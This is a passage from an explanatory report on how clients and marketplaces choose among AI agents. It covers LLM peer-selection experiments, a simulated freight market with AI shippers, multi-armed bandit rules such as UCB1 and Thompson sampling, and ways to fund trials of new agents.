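In this test, the better peer was hard to identify, and choosing the worse one did little harm. Even with 25 answers from each peer, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is more than the true gap of 10. Sending all 50 questions to the worse peer gives only five fewer correct answers, on average, than sending them all to the better one.

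Variations on the test gave more worrying results. When one peer was right 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, Qwen still often sent nearly all the questions to the worse peer. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to early results, but the prompt always listed the worse peer first, so a bias towards the first option could also explain it. When the peers were right 60 and 40 percent of the time, Qwen favoured the worse one at the end of half the runs, no better than chance. Adding the formula of a standard exploration rule to the prompt lowered this to 23 percent. It fell to zero when a calculator worked out the formula and gave Qwen the results, which suggests that the small model could follow good advice about exploration but couldn't reliably work it out for itself.

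Choi and colleagues also had four models answer graduate-level science questions and consult each other between rounds. GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 cases, which they describe as commitment to an apparently arbitrary favourite. Their accuracy figures suggest that Qwen was a sensible first choice that GPT-5 failed to reconsider. In the trial phase, Qwen's initial answers were right 35 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Llama and 10 percent for Mistral, the other two small models. After one round of consultation, Mistral's answers were right 46 percent of the time and Qwen's 24 percent. GPT-5 might not have gained much by switching to Mistral, though, since Mistral may have improved by copying GPT-5's answers.

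The paper has one test with newer models, which grouped GPT-5.4 mini and nano with GPT-4 and GPT-5. In that test, models that chose for themselves had about as much regret as models that used MACE, the paper's rule for forcing exploration. Choi and colleagues suggest that the four models were too similar for the choice of peer to matter much. The test therefore can't show whether the newer models explore well, and the paper doesn't cover any of the larger models released since GPT-5.

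### Fifty shippers with the same favourite

Newcomers normally benefit when clients disagree. If each of 50 clients has an independent 5 percent chance of trying a new agent, the newcomer has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one job. If all 50 always make the same decision, the newcomer's chance is 5 percent. AI selectors may be closer to the second case, because many use the same few models and read the same listings.

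Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested this in a simulated freight market. On each of 30 days, each of 50 AI shippers had one load to send with one of 20 carriers. Shippers saw each carrier's price, customer rating, number of rated shipments, size and specialty, and listed three carriers in order of preference. The load went to the first carrier on the list with room left that day. Carriers that turned work away raised their prices, and carriers gained new ratings only by delivering loads.

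The shippers used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the first day, a single carrier received up to 38 of the 50 requests. All three companies' models had the same favourite in any given set of carriers, but the favourite changed with the set. In one set, the favourite was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, so each shipper had a good reason to choose it.

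Participants in the music experiment influenced each other through the download counts, whereas the AI shippers agreed without seeing each other's choices because they judged the same information in the same way. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Neither giving the shippers a mixture of the three companies' models nor displaying each carrier's popularity had a clearly detectable effect on market concentration. With five runs of each variation, Ezaki and colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

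The early favourite lost its lead in the run that Ezaki and colleagues describe in most detail. Its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent, while its price climbed to the maximum within 13 days. Across five such runs, the combined share of the three most popular carriers fell from an average of 79 percent to 42 percent, still above the 18 percent that random choice would have given them.

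Much of the displaced work went to carriers with few or no ratings, and the cold-start trap that economists have documented in human hiring did not appear. One carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a displayed rating of 0.25 from four early reviews, the kind of unlucky start that shut J out permanently. That carrier went on to deliver 81 loads, and its rating rose to 0.84.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether rising prices or full capacity had helped the newcomers. When they made prices react at a fifth of the normal speed, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up in about the same position. Carriers that had started without ratings still delivered 160 loads, compared with 196 at the normal speed. Full capacity therefore accounted for most of the newcomers' gains, and prices mainly affected how quickly the favourite lost its lead. This shift towards newcomers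 raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight.

Not every run spread the work so well. In one, the favourite still had 58 to 68 percent of first choices among shippers that cared most about reliability, capacity or specialty, and four carriers received no first choices in the final days. Most of the variation between runs came from which carriers and loads the simulation drew.

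### List length and spare capacity

The number of carriers on each shipper's list also mattered. Ezaki and colleagues gave each shipper a random selection of 3, 5, 10 or 15 carriers, or all 20.

| Shippers' model | Final share of the top three carriers, lists of up to 10 | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 26–31% | 43% |
| Claude | 25–31% | 25–31% |
| Gemini | Lower than with 20 | 51% |

Longer lists concentrate demand partly because the favourite appears on more of them. With a random list of five, only a quarter of shippers can see the favourite, so the others have to choose someone else. Ezaki and colleagues replayed the first day's preferences with different list lengths and no market reactions, and longer lists again produced more concentration. However, most of the increase in the replay came between lists of three and ten, whereas in the full GPT simulation it came between ten and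 fifteen. The favourite's greater visibility doesn't explain why the increase in the full simulation started at about ten, or why Claude's shippers, who faced the same lists, remained spread out.

A registry could use short random lists to get newcomers noticed, but this would also hide the best agent from many clients. Shippers in the freight simulation did better financially with short lists, but the simulation understates the harm of missing the best agent because a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered a load.

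Showing how much room each carrier had left that day was the most effective change. Compared with ten ordinary runs, it cut the top three carriers' final share from 46 to 29 percent and more than doubled the shippers' average gain per load. Shippers avoided carriers that were nearly full, so they never rushed to one favourite. An agent marketplace could display queue lengths or expected waiting times.

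### Would busy AI agents turn work away?

The freight result is the strongest evidence here against permanent lock-in, but it depends on a tight capacity limit. A typical carrier could take only about two to four average loads a day, so a favourite with 38 requests had to refuse most of them. Ezaki and colleagues varied how fast prices changed but never relaxed the capacity limit. AI agents that can run in many copies may never fill up, although request limits, shortages of computing power or higher prices at busy times could still send some work to newcomers.

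Reliability in the simulation also affected only a carrier's reviews, never its deliveries, so shippers risked nothing by trying an unknown carrier. They didn't know this, and some had instructions to put reliability first, so their willingness to use newcomers may be genuine. But no shipper had a bad experience with a newcomer that might have discouraged it from trying another. For the same reason, the simulation can't show whether better information about quality would help. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration, but this was in a market where reliability made no practical difference.

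The simulation probably exaggerates how much real AI selectors would agree. All 50 shippers had the same prompt apart from one line stating their priority. Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day rush as an upper bound. Companies that write their own instructions, keep private records and have different needs would probably spread their choices more widely. A marketplace could check both conditions in its own logs by counting how often its busiest agents turn work away and how often clients with similar tasks choose the same agent.

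## Which selection rules keep new agents in play?

A selector that always picks the agent with the highest score can shut out a good agent after one failure. To avoid this, it must also give some work to agents that don't look best. Deciding which agents get work, and how much, is the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the gambler pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. Similarly, sending an invoice to A doesn't show how C would have handled it.

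### Random trials at a fixed rate

The simplest rule, *epsilon-greedy*, sends a fixed share of jobs to agents picked at random and the rest to the agent with the best average. If the share is 10 percent and A, B and C are the only candidates, each gets about 33 random jobs per 1,000. After roughly 300 jobs, C's record would be as long as B's is now.

Under this rule, J, the 90 percent agent that failed its first job, would still get about one job in twenty, and a few successes would put it ahead of H, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. But H would also keep getting one job in twenty, even after thousands of results had shown that it was worse. The selector would therefore lose about 5 successes per 1,000 jobs for as long as it runs. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a constant rate of random trials makes regret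 grow in proportion to the number of jobs.

Auer and colleagues' remedy is to experiment less as evidence accumulates. At job n, the selector picks at random with probability cK/(d²n), capped at 1, where K is the number of agents, c is a tuning constant, and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best agent and the runner-up. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of n. But the selector doesn't know the gap. With three agents, c = 5 (about the level at which the proof gives its cleanest result), and d set to a gap of 5 percentage points, the selector would pick at random for the first 6,000 jobs. In simulations, this rule nearly always performed best when Auer and colleagues tuned c to the problem, but its performance fell quickly when they didn't.

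*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives a schedule that doesn't depend on the gap. It assigns job t at random with probability (K ln t / t)^(1/3), where K is the number of agents. For three agents, that is 27 percent at the thousandth job and 3.5 percent at the millionth. This schedule has more regret in the long run than one that uses the gap. Both schedules spread their random trials evenly across agents, so an agent that has failed 50 jobs in a row gets as many as one that has failed once.

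### Upper confidence bounds

A selector can instead aim its trials at the agents it knows least about. UCB1, the best-known rule in Auer and colleagues' paper, gives each agent the score

average + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of jobs so far and n_j is the number that agent j has done. The selector picks the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, large enough that the agent's true success rate very probably lies below the total. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.

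| Agent | Average | Bonus after 210 jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (180 of 200) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| B (9 of 10) | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| C (no record) | none | undefined | UCB1 tries C first |

A score above 1 is useful only for ranking the agents, since a success rate can't exceed 1. B ranks above A because its average is less certain, while Cairn's shrinkage does the opposite with the same two records. A publisher should shrink B's score to avoid overstating its record, but a selector that wants to learn about B should raise it. A registry can support both uses by publishing the counts.

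UCB1 gives new agents several chances. If C fails its first job, its score of 3.27 is still the highest of the three. The score falls to 2.31 after a second failure, and C drops behind B only after a third. Auer and colleagues also tested a variant that cuts the bonus to about a third for short records like these, which would give A a score of 0.98 and B 1.27. The variant did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, though they couldn't prove a bound on its regret.

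### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the selector draws one random success rate from each agent's Beta curve before each job and hires the agent with the highest draw. The Roblox image system described earlier works this way.

With uniform priors, a draw for C beats a draw for A about 10 percent of the time. C also has to beat B, so its chance of getting the next job is about 9 percent, compared with 30 percent for B and 61 percent for A. If C gets the job, a success raises its chance of outdrawing A to 20 percent and a failure lowers it to about 1 percent. That is a much harsher penalty for failure than under UCB1, but the chance never reaches zero. It also depends on the starting prior, and under Beta(8,2) C would outdraw A about 24 percent of the time before doing any work.

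The randomness in Thompson sampling helps when many clients share one registry. Suppose 50 clients read the records of A, B and C at the same time. Under UCB1, all 50 send their next job to C, so if C is bad, all 50 jobs suffer. Under Thompson sampling, about four or five try C, 15 use B, and the rest stay with A. This randomness would also weaken the herding that Ezaki and colleagues saw among their AI shippers, since clients with the same information would no longer all make the same choice.

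### A bonus that fades and a quota that doesn't

For UCB1, Auer and colleagues proved that regret after n jobs is at most

8 × Σ (ln n / Δ_i) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ_i

where Δ_i is the gap between agent i and the best agent, and the sums run over the inferior agents. For H and J, the limit is about 740 lost successes in 10,000 jobs and 1,110 in a million. A hundred times as much work raises it by only half. The actual losses would be much smaller, as the table shows. Its UCB1 figures are approximations based on where the two agents' scores balance.

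| Rule | Successes lost in 10,000 jobs | In 1,000,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, if it has shut J out | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 percent random trials | about 50 | about 5,000 |
| UCB1 | about 90 | about 250 |
| Long-run minimum | about 20 | about 30 |

The last row comes from a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins, which Auer and colleagues restate. Over n jobs, any rule that works reliably whatever the true rates are must, in the long run, try an inferior agent at least ln n / D times, where D measures how much its results differ from the best agent's. For H, that is about 310 jobs in the first million. Such a rule has to try bad agents sometimes, but UCB1 tries them several times more often than it needs to.

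Thompson sampling has similar guarantees. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives both rules a regret of order (K/Δ) ln T over T jobs when the gap is Δ, and of order √(KT ln T) in the worst case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives √(KT) as the best worst-case rate any rule can achieve. At that rate, 100 times as many jobs produce ten times the total regret, so the regret per job falls to a tenth.

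UCB1 gives H about 900 of the first 10,000 jobs, but only about 1,600 of the next 990,000. H's bonus fades because each additional result shrinks it, while ln n, which increases it, grows very slowly. A permanent 5 percent quota would give H 49,500 of those later jobs, when there is almost nothing left to learn about it.

At 10,000 jobs, however, the fixed 10 percent rate has lower regret than UCB1. The benefit of logarithmic regret appears only in the long run, and a company that checks 3,000 invoices a year may never run enough jobs to see it. For a selector of that size, Thompson sampling with a sensible prior looks like the best default, because it needs no tuning constant and starts from what the selector already knows about newcomers.

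### Rules that take the job into account

So far, each rule gives an agent one estimate for every kind of work. *LinUCB* predicts the result from a list of features, x, which describe the job or the agent, and picks the agent with the highest value of

θ̂ᵀx + α √(xᵀM⁻¹x)

The first part is the predicted result, computed with weights θ̂ learned from past jobs. The second part is the uncertainty bonus, which α scales. The matrix M usually starts as the identity matrix, and the selector adds xxᵀ to it after each job.

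Suppose there are two features, one that equals 1 for invoices and one that equals 1 for contracts. After its 200 invoices, A's bonus is α/√201, or about 0.07α, on an invoice and the full α on a contract. LinUCB therefore gives A the same bonus on a contract as it gives a new agent, so A's long record on invoices doesn't keep other agents from being chosen for contracts.

LinUCB can shut out new agents such as C, though, because it starts their predictions at zero rather than at the market average. With α = 0.5, the scores for an invoice are 0.93 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.50 for C. LinUCB's bonus has no ln n term, so C's score doesn't rise while it waits, and C never gets a job while A or B performs well. Starting C's prediction at a realistic level would avoid this.

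Choi and colleagues' MACE rule builds on LinUCB and describes each peer with nine numbers. Three measure how much the peer's latest answer differs from the selector's own, by comparing single words, word pairs and word triples. Three measure how unusual that answer is within the group. The last three are the peer's average past reward, the round of discussion, and a constant.

If rewards are a linear function of these features, MACE's expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, while always picking the highest average can lose a fixed amount per job. But with three peers and α = 3, the bound exceeds 10,000 after 10,000 jobs, which is too loose to rule anything out. The theory also assumes that each peer's ability stays fixed, but the peers in the experiments revised their answers as they talked.

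In those experiments, the agents learned on half the questions and then answered the rest with MACE's weights frozen. For comparison, Choi and colleagues prompted the agents to balance exploration and exploitation themselves, using the same features and history as MACE. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers after the last round of discussion.

| Test | MACE | Prompted to explore | Random partner |
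|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, while learning | 31.3 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| HotpotQA, afterwards | 26.9 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| GPQA, while learning | 54.0 | 43.4 | 47.5 |
| GPQA, afterwards | 57.6 | 46.0 | 43.9 |
| Math500, while learning | 64.5 | 61.8 | 56.1 |
| Math500, afterwards | 68.3 | 60.3 | 57.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |

MACE came first every time. Prompted agents did worse than agents with random partners in three of the seven rows, including the last, where MACE used the weights it had learned on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, MACE worked best when the size of the bonus, α, was between 0.5 and 1. When α was 0.1, MACE had more regret than random choice.

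These gains are weaker evidence for hiring than they look. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the two tests that required combining several documents, ten copies of the same model each held a different document, and different agents held the useful documents for each question. A peer's track record couldn't show whether it had a useful document, so MACE must have gained on these tests mainly by comparing the peers' current answers. A client choosing among A, B and C usually can't do that, because it would have to pay all three for an answer first. MACE also learned from graded answers, and many clients have no answer key.

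In the GPQA and Math500 tests, most of the improvement went to weak models, which had more to gain from their partners. GPT-5 finished the first half of GPQA at 66.7 percent with MACE and 70.7 percent with random partners, a difference of four questions.

### Agents that change and agents that keep arriving

UCB1 assumes that each agent's success rate stays the same. Suppose J has done 9,000 jobs at 90 percent when an update cuts its rate to 70 percent. J would have to do another 9,000 jobs before its overall average fell to H's 80 percent.

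Two common variants drop or down-weight old results. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last few hundred or thousand jobs. Discounted UCB keeps every result but multiplies the weight of old ones by a number slightly below 1 after each new job, much as Taberner-Miller's router did. If A has done all the work in the window, B and C have no results left in it, so the selector tries them again as if they were new. This gives an agent a second chance after an unlucky start or a bad version.

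The drawback is that the uncertainty bonus no longer fades. With a window of 1,000 jobs, UCB1's formula would give H about a quarter of the work indefinitely, losing 25 successes per 1,000 jobs. With a window of 10,000, the loss falls to about 9 per 1,000. Forgetting is therefore worthwhile only if agents change that often. Theory offers limited guidance when language models are involved. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found only a few papers with strong regret guarantees, particularly for changing conditions.

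A steady stream of new agents causes a similar problem. If the best agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, UCB1 would give a newcomer that succeeds half the time about 95 of the first 10,000 jobs. If such a newcomer arrived every 100 jobs, trials would take up nearly all the work. Lai and Robbins's limit for an agent this weak is only about 18 jobs, so a rule that needs fewer trials helps a lot. A prior based on how past newcomers turned out also helps, because weak newcomers then get fewer trials.

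A fixed trial rate is also easier to justify when new agents keep arriving, because the selector always has more to learn. When the candidates stay the same, the linear regret of a fixed rate is wasteful. If one newcomer arrives per 1,000 jobs and each gets 20 trial jobs, trials permanently take up 2 percent of the work. That can be sensible, although an agent that returns under a new name would get the 20 jobs again.

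### Guaranteed exposure

Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling guarantees an agent a lasting share of the work. In *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran both rules on a problem with 14 options. After two million rounds, almost every choice went to one option, even though another was only slightly worse.

Their alternative gives each agent a share of the work in proportion to its merit. An agent with success rate μ gets

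f(μ) / (sum of f over all agents)

where f is a merit function that the operator chooses. To run this as a form of Thompson sampling, a selector draws a success rate for each agent, works out the shares that those rates would justify, and picks an agent at random according to the shares. The choice of f matters a great deal, as H and J show.

| Merit function | H's share | Successes lost per 1,000 jobs |
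|---|---|---|
| e^(4μ) | 40% | 40 |
| e^(10μ) | 27% | 27 |
| e^(50μ) | 0.7% | 0.7 |

Wang and colleagues proved that their methods' regret grows roughly with √(KT), measured against the fair allocation rather than against always using the best agent. The 27 successes lost per 1,000 jobs with e^(10μ) therefore don't count as regret, and comparing this result with UCB1's requires adding them back.

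A selector that makes several picks at once can't always choose agents in exact proportion to their merit, as *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) notes for options whose state changes. If a client hires two of three agents for every job, and one has 80 percent of the total merit, that agent would have to fill 1.6 of the two places on each job, but it can fill only one.

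An operator can also guarantee each agent a minimum share of jobs regardless of merit. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019), each agent's guaranteed share must be below 1/K, where K is the number of agents. Whenever agents fall too far behind their quotas, the selector gives the next job to the one furthest behind. Otherwise it follows UCB1 or any other learning rule. The guarantee holds after every job, not only at the end of a long period.

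In the long run, such a guarantee lowers the overall success rate. Each inferior agent lowers it by its guaranteed share times its gap to the best agent, and these losses add up. A 5 percent share for H lowers overall success by 0.5 percentage points. If the best agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same share for an agent that succeeds half the time lowers it by 2 points. Early on, the guarantee can cause no extra loss, because H's 5 percent would be 500 of the first 10,000 jobs, fewer than UCB1 would give it anyway. Patil and colleagues show that ordinary regret grows logarithmically while the quota is below the number of jobs UCB1 might use for exploration, and linearly once the quota is above it.

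A client that wants only good invoice checks should avoid permanent guarantees, unless it needs a backup supplier with an up-to-date record. A marketplace has more reason to offer them, because sellers without customers leave.

### Who pays for a failed trial?

Regret measures total losses, not who bears them. Suppose again that a correct invoice check is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $40. A job is then worth $5 on average with A and −$15 with an agent that fails half the time. Giving such an agent 20 trial jobs costs the clients about $400, plus whatever they pay the agent.

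If one company runs all 20 jobs, it bears the losses from the trial but also benefits from what it learns. In a marketplace, the clients who happen to get the newcomer bear the losses, while later clients and the newcomer's developer get most of the benefit, so each client would rather let someone else go first. Bandit methods were first developed for medical trials, where testing a treatment on patients raises the same conflict and doctors ask for consent. A marketplace that assigns newcomers at random should at least tell clients and let them refuse.

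The least risky way to keep new agents in play is to try them on tasks where mistakes do little damage. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by how critical they are, how easily someone can verify the result and whether the effects can be undone. A new agent such as C could draft an email or flag a suspicious invoice long before anyone let it send the email or make the payment. The resulting record should count for less when someone considers C for harder tasks.

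A client can also run C in parallel with A on the same invoice and use only A's answer. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the router in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*. The language model and the agent answered the same stored questions, so differences in difficulty couldn't favour either one.

Running both agents on the same invoices also reduces checking. Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time and C 95 percent, with independent errors and a simple yes-or-no verdict on each invoice. They disagree on 14 percent of invoices, and a human needs to check only those, because when the agents agree, they are either both right or both wrong. About 420 invoices, with about 60 disagreements, would give the client an 80 percent chance of detecting that C is better. If the client instead split the invoices between the agents, it would need about 420 for each and would have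 to check them all.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses the same expense differently. Its method picks a model by an upper confidence bound, then requests feedback on the past prompt that would most reduce its uncertainty about that model.

Parallel trials have limits, though. The client pays for two agents, and C sees the client's data. Tasks that change something in the outside world also can't simply run twice. For example, two agents can't both pay the same bill, so C would have to make its payment in a sandbox, where fewer surprises may come up than in real use.

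### Authority that grows with the record

Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*, under which low-trust agents face spending caps and mandatory oversight and gain freedom as their reputation improves. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent with a good enough reputation could get standing permissions. For high-stakes tasks, even a reputable agent would get access only for the duration of the job, and would sometimes need a person's approval first. If an agent's reputation score suddenly dropped, the system would revoke its access immediately. They report no tests of this design.

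They don't give a formula for the caps, but a client could derive one from the rule of thumb that an agent with n jobs free of a certain error may still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n. If the client accepts an expected loss of $10 per job and a misdirected payment loses the full amount, the cap is $10 × n/3. C could handle payments of up to $100 after 30 clean jobs, $1,000 after 300 and $10,000 after 3,000.

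C can then start work on its first day without exposing the client to a large loss. But the cap works only if C's behaviour on small payments predicts its behaviour on large ones. That is doubtful when an agent's developer might be waiting for a payment worth stealing. The cap also leaves the most valuable jobs with established agents for a long time, so supervised trials at higher payment levels would also be needed.

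### When exploration is a mistake

Exploration is worthwhile only if enough work remains to use what it reveals. Suppose A succeeds 90 percent of the time, while C has a 20 percent chance of being an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time and an 80 percent chance of being one that succeeds only half the time. Trying C on 20 jobs would nearly always show which it is, but would produce about 6.2 fewer successes on average than giving those jobs to A. Afterwards, the client would gain an average of 0.01 successes per job from the chance that C is better. It would need about 620 further jobs to break even, so it should stay with A if it has only 200 invoices left.

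When the amount of work is known in advance, a selection rule can use it to set the exploration bonus. *Ballad* (2026) describes a router that chooses which language model writes each candidate program in an automated search with a fixed budget. The router gives each model a bonus of β√(log T / n), where T is the whole budget, n is the number of times the router has used the model, and β sets the strength of the bonus. Since T doesn't change, a model's bonus never grows while it goes unused, which concentrates exploration near the start.

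Irreversible harm is a stronger reason not to explore. UCB1 would send C the next job even if it were a $10 million security audit or a deletion of customer records. Its guarantee limits the number of lost successes but not the damage from each one, and the first could bankrupt the client. The selector should therefore apply these rules only to jobs on which it can tolerate a failure, and decide separately who may do the others.

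A very large number of candidates is a problem even when each trial is harmless. UCB1 tries every agent once before comparing them, so with 10,000 agents and 1,000 jobs it would run out of jobs before it had tried them all. Trying a random sample of newcomers is more practical. If one newcomer in twenty is better than A, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one who is better.

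Trying 59 agents on 20 jobs each still takes 1,180 jobs, and the best record may be due to luck. Even if all 59 succeeded only 80 percent of the time, there would be about an even chance that at least one got all 20 jobs right. The selector should therefore test the apparent winner on new jobs before replacing A with it.

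## What can a marketplace do to help new agents enter?

The newcomer C from the earlier example has a 20 percent chance of being better than A and an 80 percent chance of succeeding only half the time. If a correct invoice check is again worth $10 and a mistake loses $40, 20 trial jobs cost about $310 on average. After the trial, the chance that C is better is worth about 50 cents per job. A company with 10,000 invoices still to check would therefore gain about $4,700 on average by running the trial.

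If those invoices belong to 10,000 different companies, each would lose about $15.50 by giving its one job to C, so each would rather another company try C first. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) points out that C may then never be tried. Because a marketplace handles all 10,000 jobs, it can gain from a trial that no single client would run, but it still has to get someone to run it.

### Recommendations that hide some trials

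*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) showed that a marketplace can sometimes help new agents enter without paying anyone. In the paper's example, with agents in place of its abstract options, an established agent is worth between −$1 and $5 per job and a newcomer between −$5 and $5. All values in each range are equally likely, so the averages are $2 and $0. One job reveals an agent's exact value. Clients arrive one at a time, know their place in line and care only about their own job, so the first client picks the established agent.

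If the marketplace publishes the result, the second client tries the newcomer only if the established agent turned out to be worth less than $0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries the newcomer. Suppose the marketplace instead hides the result and recommends the newcomer whenever the established agent is worth less than $1. The second client knows this rule but not the result, so the client can infer from a recommendation only that the established agent is worth between −$1 and $1. The average is $0, which is no better than the newcomer, so the client can follow the recommendation without expecting a loss. The chance of a trial doubles to one in three.

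A recommendation to the third client can mean either that the second client tried the newcomer and found it better, or that the third client is running the trial itself. The first possibility is attractive enough that the marketplace can mix in some trials that the client would refuse if it knew they were trials. Each later client can cover a further range of values.

| Client | Tries the newcomer first if the established agent is worth |
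|---|---|
| Second | less than $1.00 |
| Third | $1.00 to $2.46 |
| Fourth | $2.46 to $3.57 |
| Fifth | $3.57 to $4.45 |
| Sixth | more than $4.45 |

(The paper gives $3.23 as the third client's upper limit and ends the trials with the fourth client. The table differs because it accounts for the newcomer disappointing the second client half the time, which the paper leaves out.) From the seventh client on, everyone gets the better agent, worth $2.60 per job on average, compared with $2.25 if the marketplace publishes everything. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of clients who might have to experiment has a fixed limit, no matter how many clients arrive. When results are noisy, as they are for real agents, whole blocks of clients have to run the trial, and the average loss per client shrinks more slowly.

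The method works only if clients think the established agent could be worse than an average newcomer. Otherwise, no recommendation can persuade them to try the newcomer. A client who can see that A succeeded in 180 of 200 jobs, and who expects newcomers to succeed 59 percent of the time, is nearly certain that A is better. The marketplace also has to know something that clients don't. A registry such as ERC-8004 has no such advantage, because any client can look up the feedback. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) mentions later work that drops the first requirement and aims to explore only the options that clients can be persuaded to try.

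*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) calculates how often a marketplace can recommend an unproven newcomer before clients stop following its recommendations. Suppose a newcomer has a 40 percent chance of being good, and clients break even at 50 percent. The marketplace's own tests identify a good newcomer a quarter of the time and never approve a bad one, so it has proof of quality in 10 percent of cases. Without proof, it can still recommend the newcomer to a third of its clients, because a client who gets a recommendation then has an even chance of hiring a good agent. If it recommended the newcomer to more clients, all of them would do better to ignore it. The share would rise to a half if the tests caught half of the good newcomers, and fall to zero if there were no tests.

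In the full model, where news arrives gradually, the marketplace should start with very few such recommendations. Clients know that hardly anyone has tried the newcomer yet, so an early recommendation is not credible. The marketplace can send more over time, then stop if no good news comes for long enough. Each client's recommendations must also be hidden from other clients. If recommendations are public, the marketplace has to decide at random whether to promote the newcomer to everybody for a while.

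Kremer and colleagues report that the navigation app Waze does something like this. Its president said it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. Drivers put up with an occasional slow road, but a client whose supplier goes unpaid may be less forgiving. Trials are also harder to hide when the selector is software, because it can request the same recommendation through many accounts and compare the answers. Where mistakes are expensive, a marketplace should label its trials, even though it will then have to pay for them.

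### Paying for trials

A new agent can make up for its lack of a track record by charging less. To match A in the invoice example, C would have to charge $15.50 less per job. If A charges $2, even a free trial would not be enough, and C's developer would have to pay the client $13.50 per job.

Smaller discounts can work where mistakes do little harm. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, sent 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs on a large freelancing platform. Half came from profiles with no job history. Bids at 80 percent of the employer's budget got more callbacks than bids at the full budget, and the discount helped newcomers more than it helped veterans. They estimate that newcomers who always bid low would earn twice as much on the platform in their first year.

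Few newcomers bid low, partly because they fear it makes them look bad. In a second experiment, with 481 novices, only 5.5 percent of the control group bid below the budget. Adding one sentence saying that the employer would not judge quality by the bid raised this to 20.5 percent. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that a typical novice would need about 200 applications and $290 in fees to learn this by trial and error. A marketplace could tell developers how its clients respond to discounts at almost no cost. However, *Harvesting Ratings*, a study in *Management Science*, finds that ratings can become less informative when new sellers chase them, which discourages good sellers from entering. It suggests discouraging excessive discounts and displaying the price paid with the rating.

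The marketplace can also hire newcomers itself. The best evidence for this comes from *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014). Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers on the freelancing site oDesk for up to ten hours of data entry, published evaluations of their work, and compared them with 2,815 applicants who did not get the job. The applicants had asked for $3 an hour or less.

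Among workers with no previous oDesk job, 12 percent of those not hired found work on the site in the next two months, and they earned $10 on average. Among those who got the trial job and a short, uninformative comment with their rating, 30 percent found work, and they earned $27. The same treatment made no significant difference for workers who already had a history.

The evaluation seems to have mattered more than the job. When other employers could see only that these workers had been hired, they offered them no more work than the control group. The workers began to get more in the week after their ratings became public. Some also received a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality, which raised average earnings among experienced workers from $101 to $187 but had no clear extra effect for beginners. Among workers with good ratings, however, revealing a missed deadline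 lowered earnings over the next two months by $35.

Hiring a worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average. Across all the hired workers, the trial job raised average earnings by about $20 within two months and $66 within six. The hired workers could have taken this work from others, so Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that employment rose more where the experiment had released more newly rated workers. The estimated increase was 950 hours a week, close to the 1,010 extra hours the hired workers put in, which suggests that they displaced little other work. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. On conservative assumptions, the total benefit over six months exceeded the cost by more than $2,700, even though the data entry was useless.

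Much of that benefit came from putting idle people to work, and that part carries over poorly to AI agents. If A can run in as many copies as clients need, finding another agent just as good adds almost no capacity, though it may lower prices. Finding a better agent is worth far more than finding a better data-entry worker, because the agent can serve every client at once. So although hiring at random made sense for Pallais, a marketplace for agents should spend its money on newcomers that might beat the current best on at least one kind of job.

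In Pallais's estimates, workers received about $52,000 of the extra income and employers about $2,800. If the newcomer gets most of the gains from a trial, it makes sense for C's developer to pay the $310. A small developer may not have the money, so the marketplace could advance it and recover it from commissions on C's later work. The marketplace would lose the advance if C failed. Alternatively, the marketplace could cover the trial by charging clients an extra 3.1 cents on each of the next 10,000 jobs. Clients would get most of the benefit if C kept its prices low.

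Paying clients just to use a newcomer is less promising. Che and Hörner point out that a payment doesn't guarantee a genuine trial and may attract a biased group of reviewers. The marketplace should instead pay for results it can check. Under Kremer and colleagues' model, a marketplace with a small budget should spend all of it on the second client, who is the first able to try the newcomer.

### Testing newcomers in bulk

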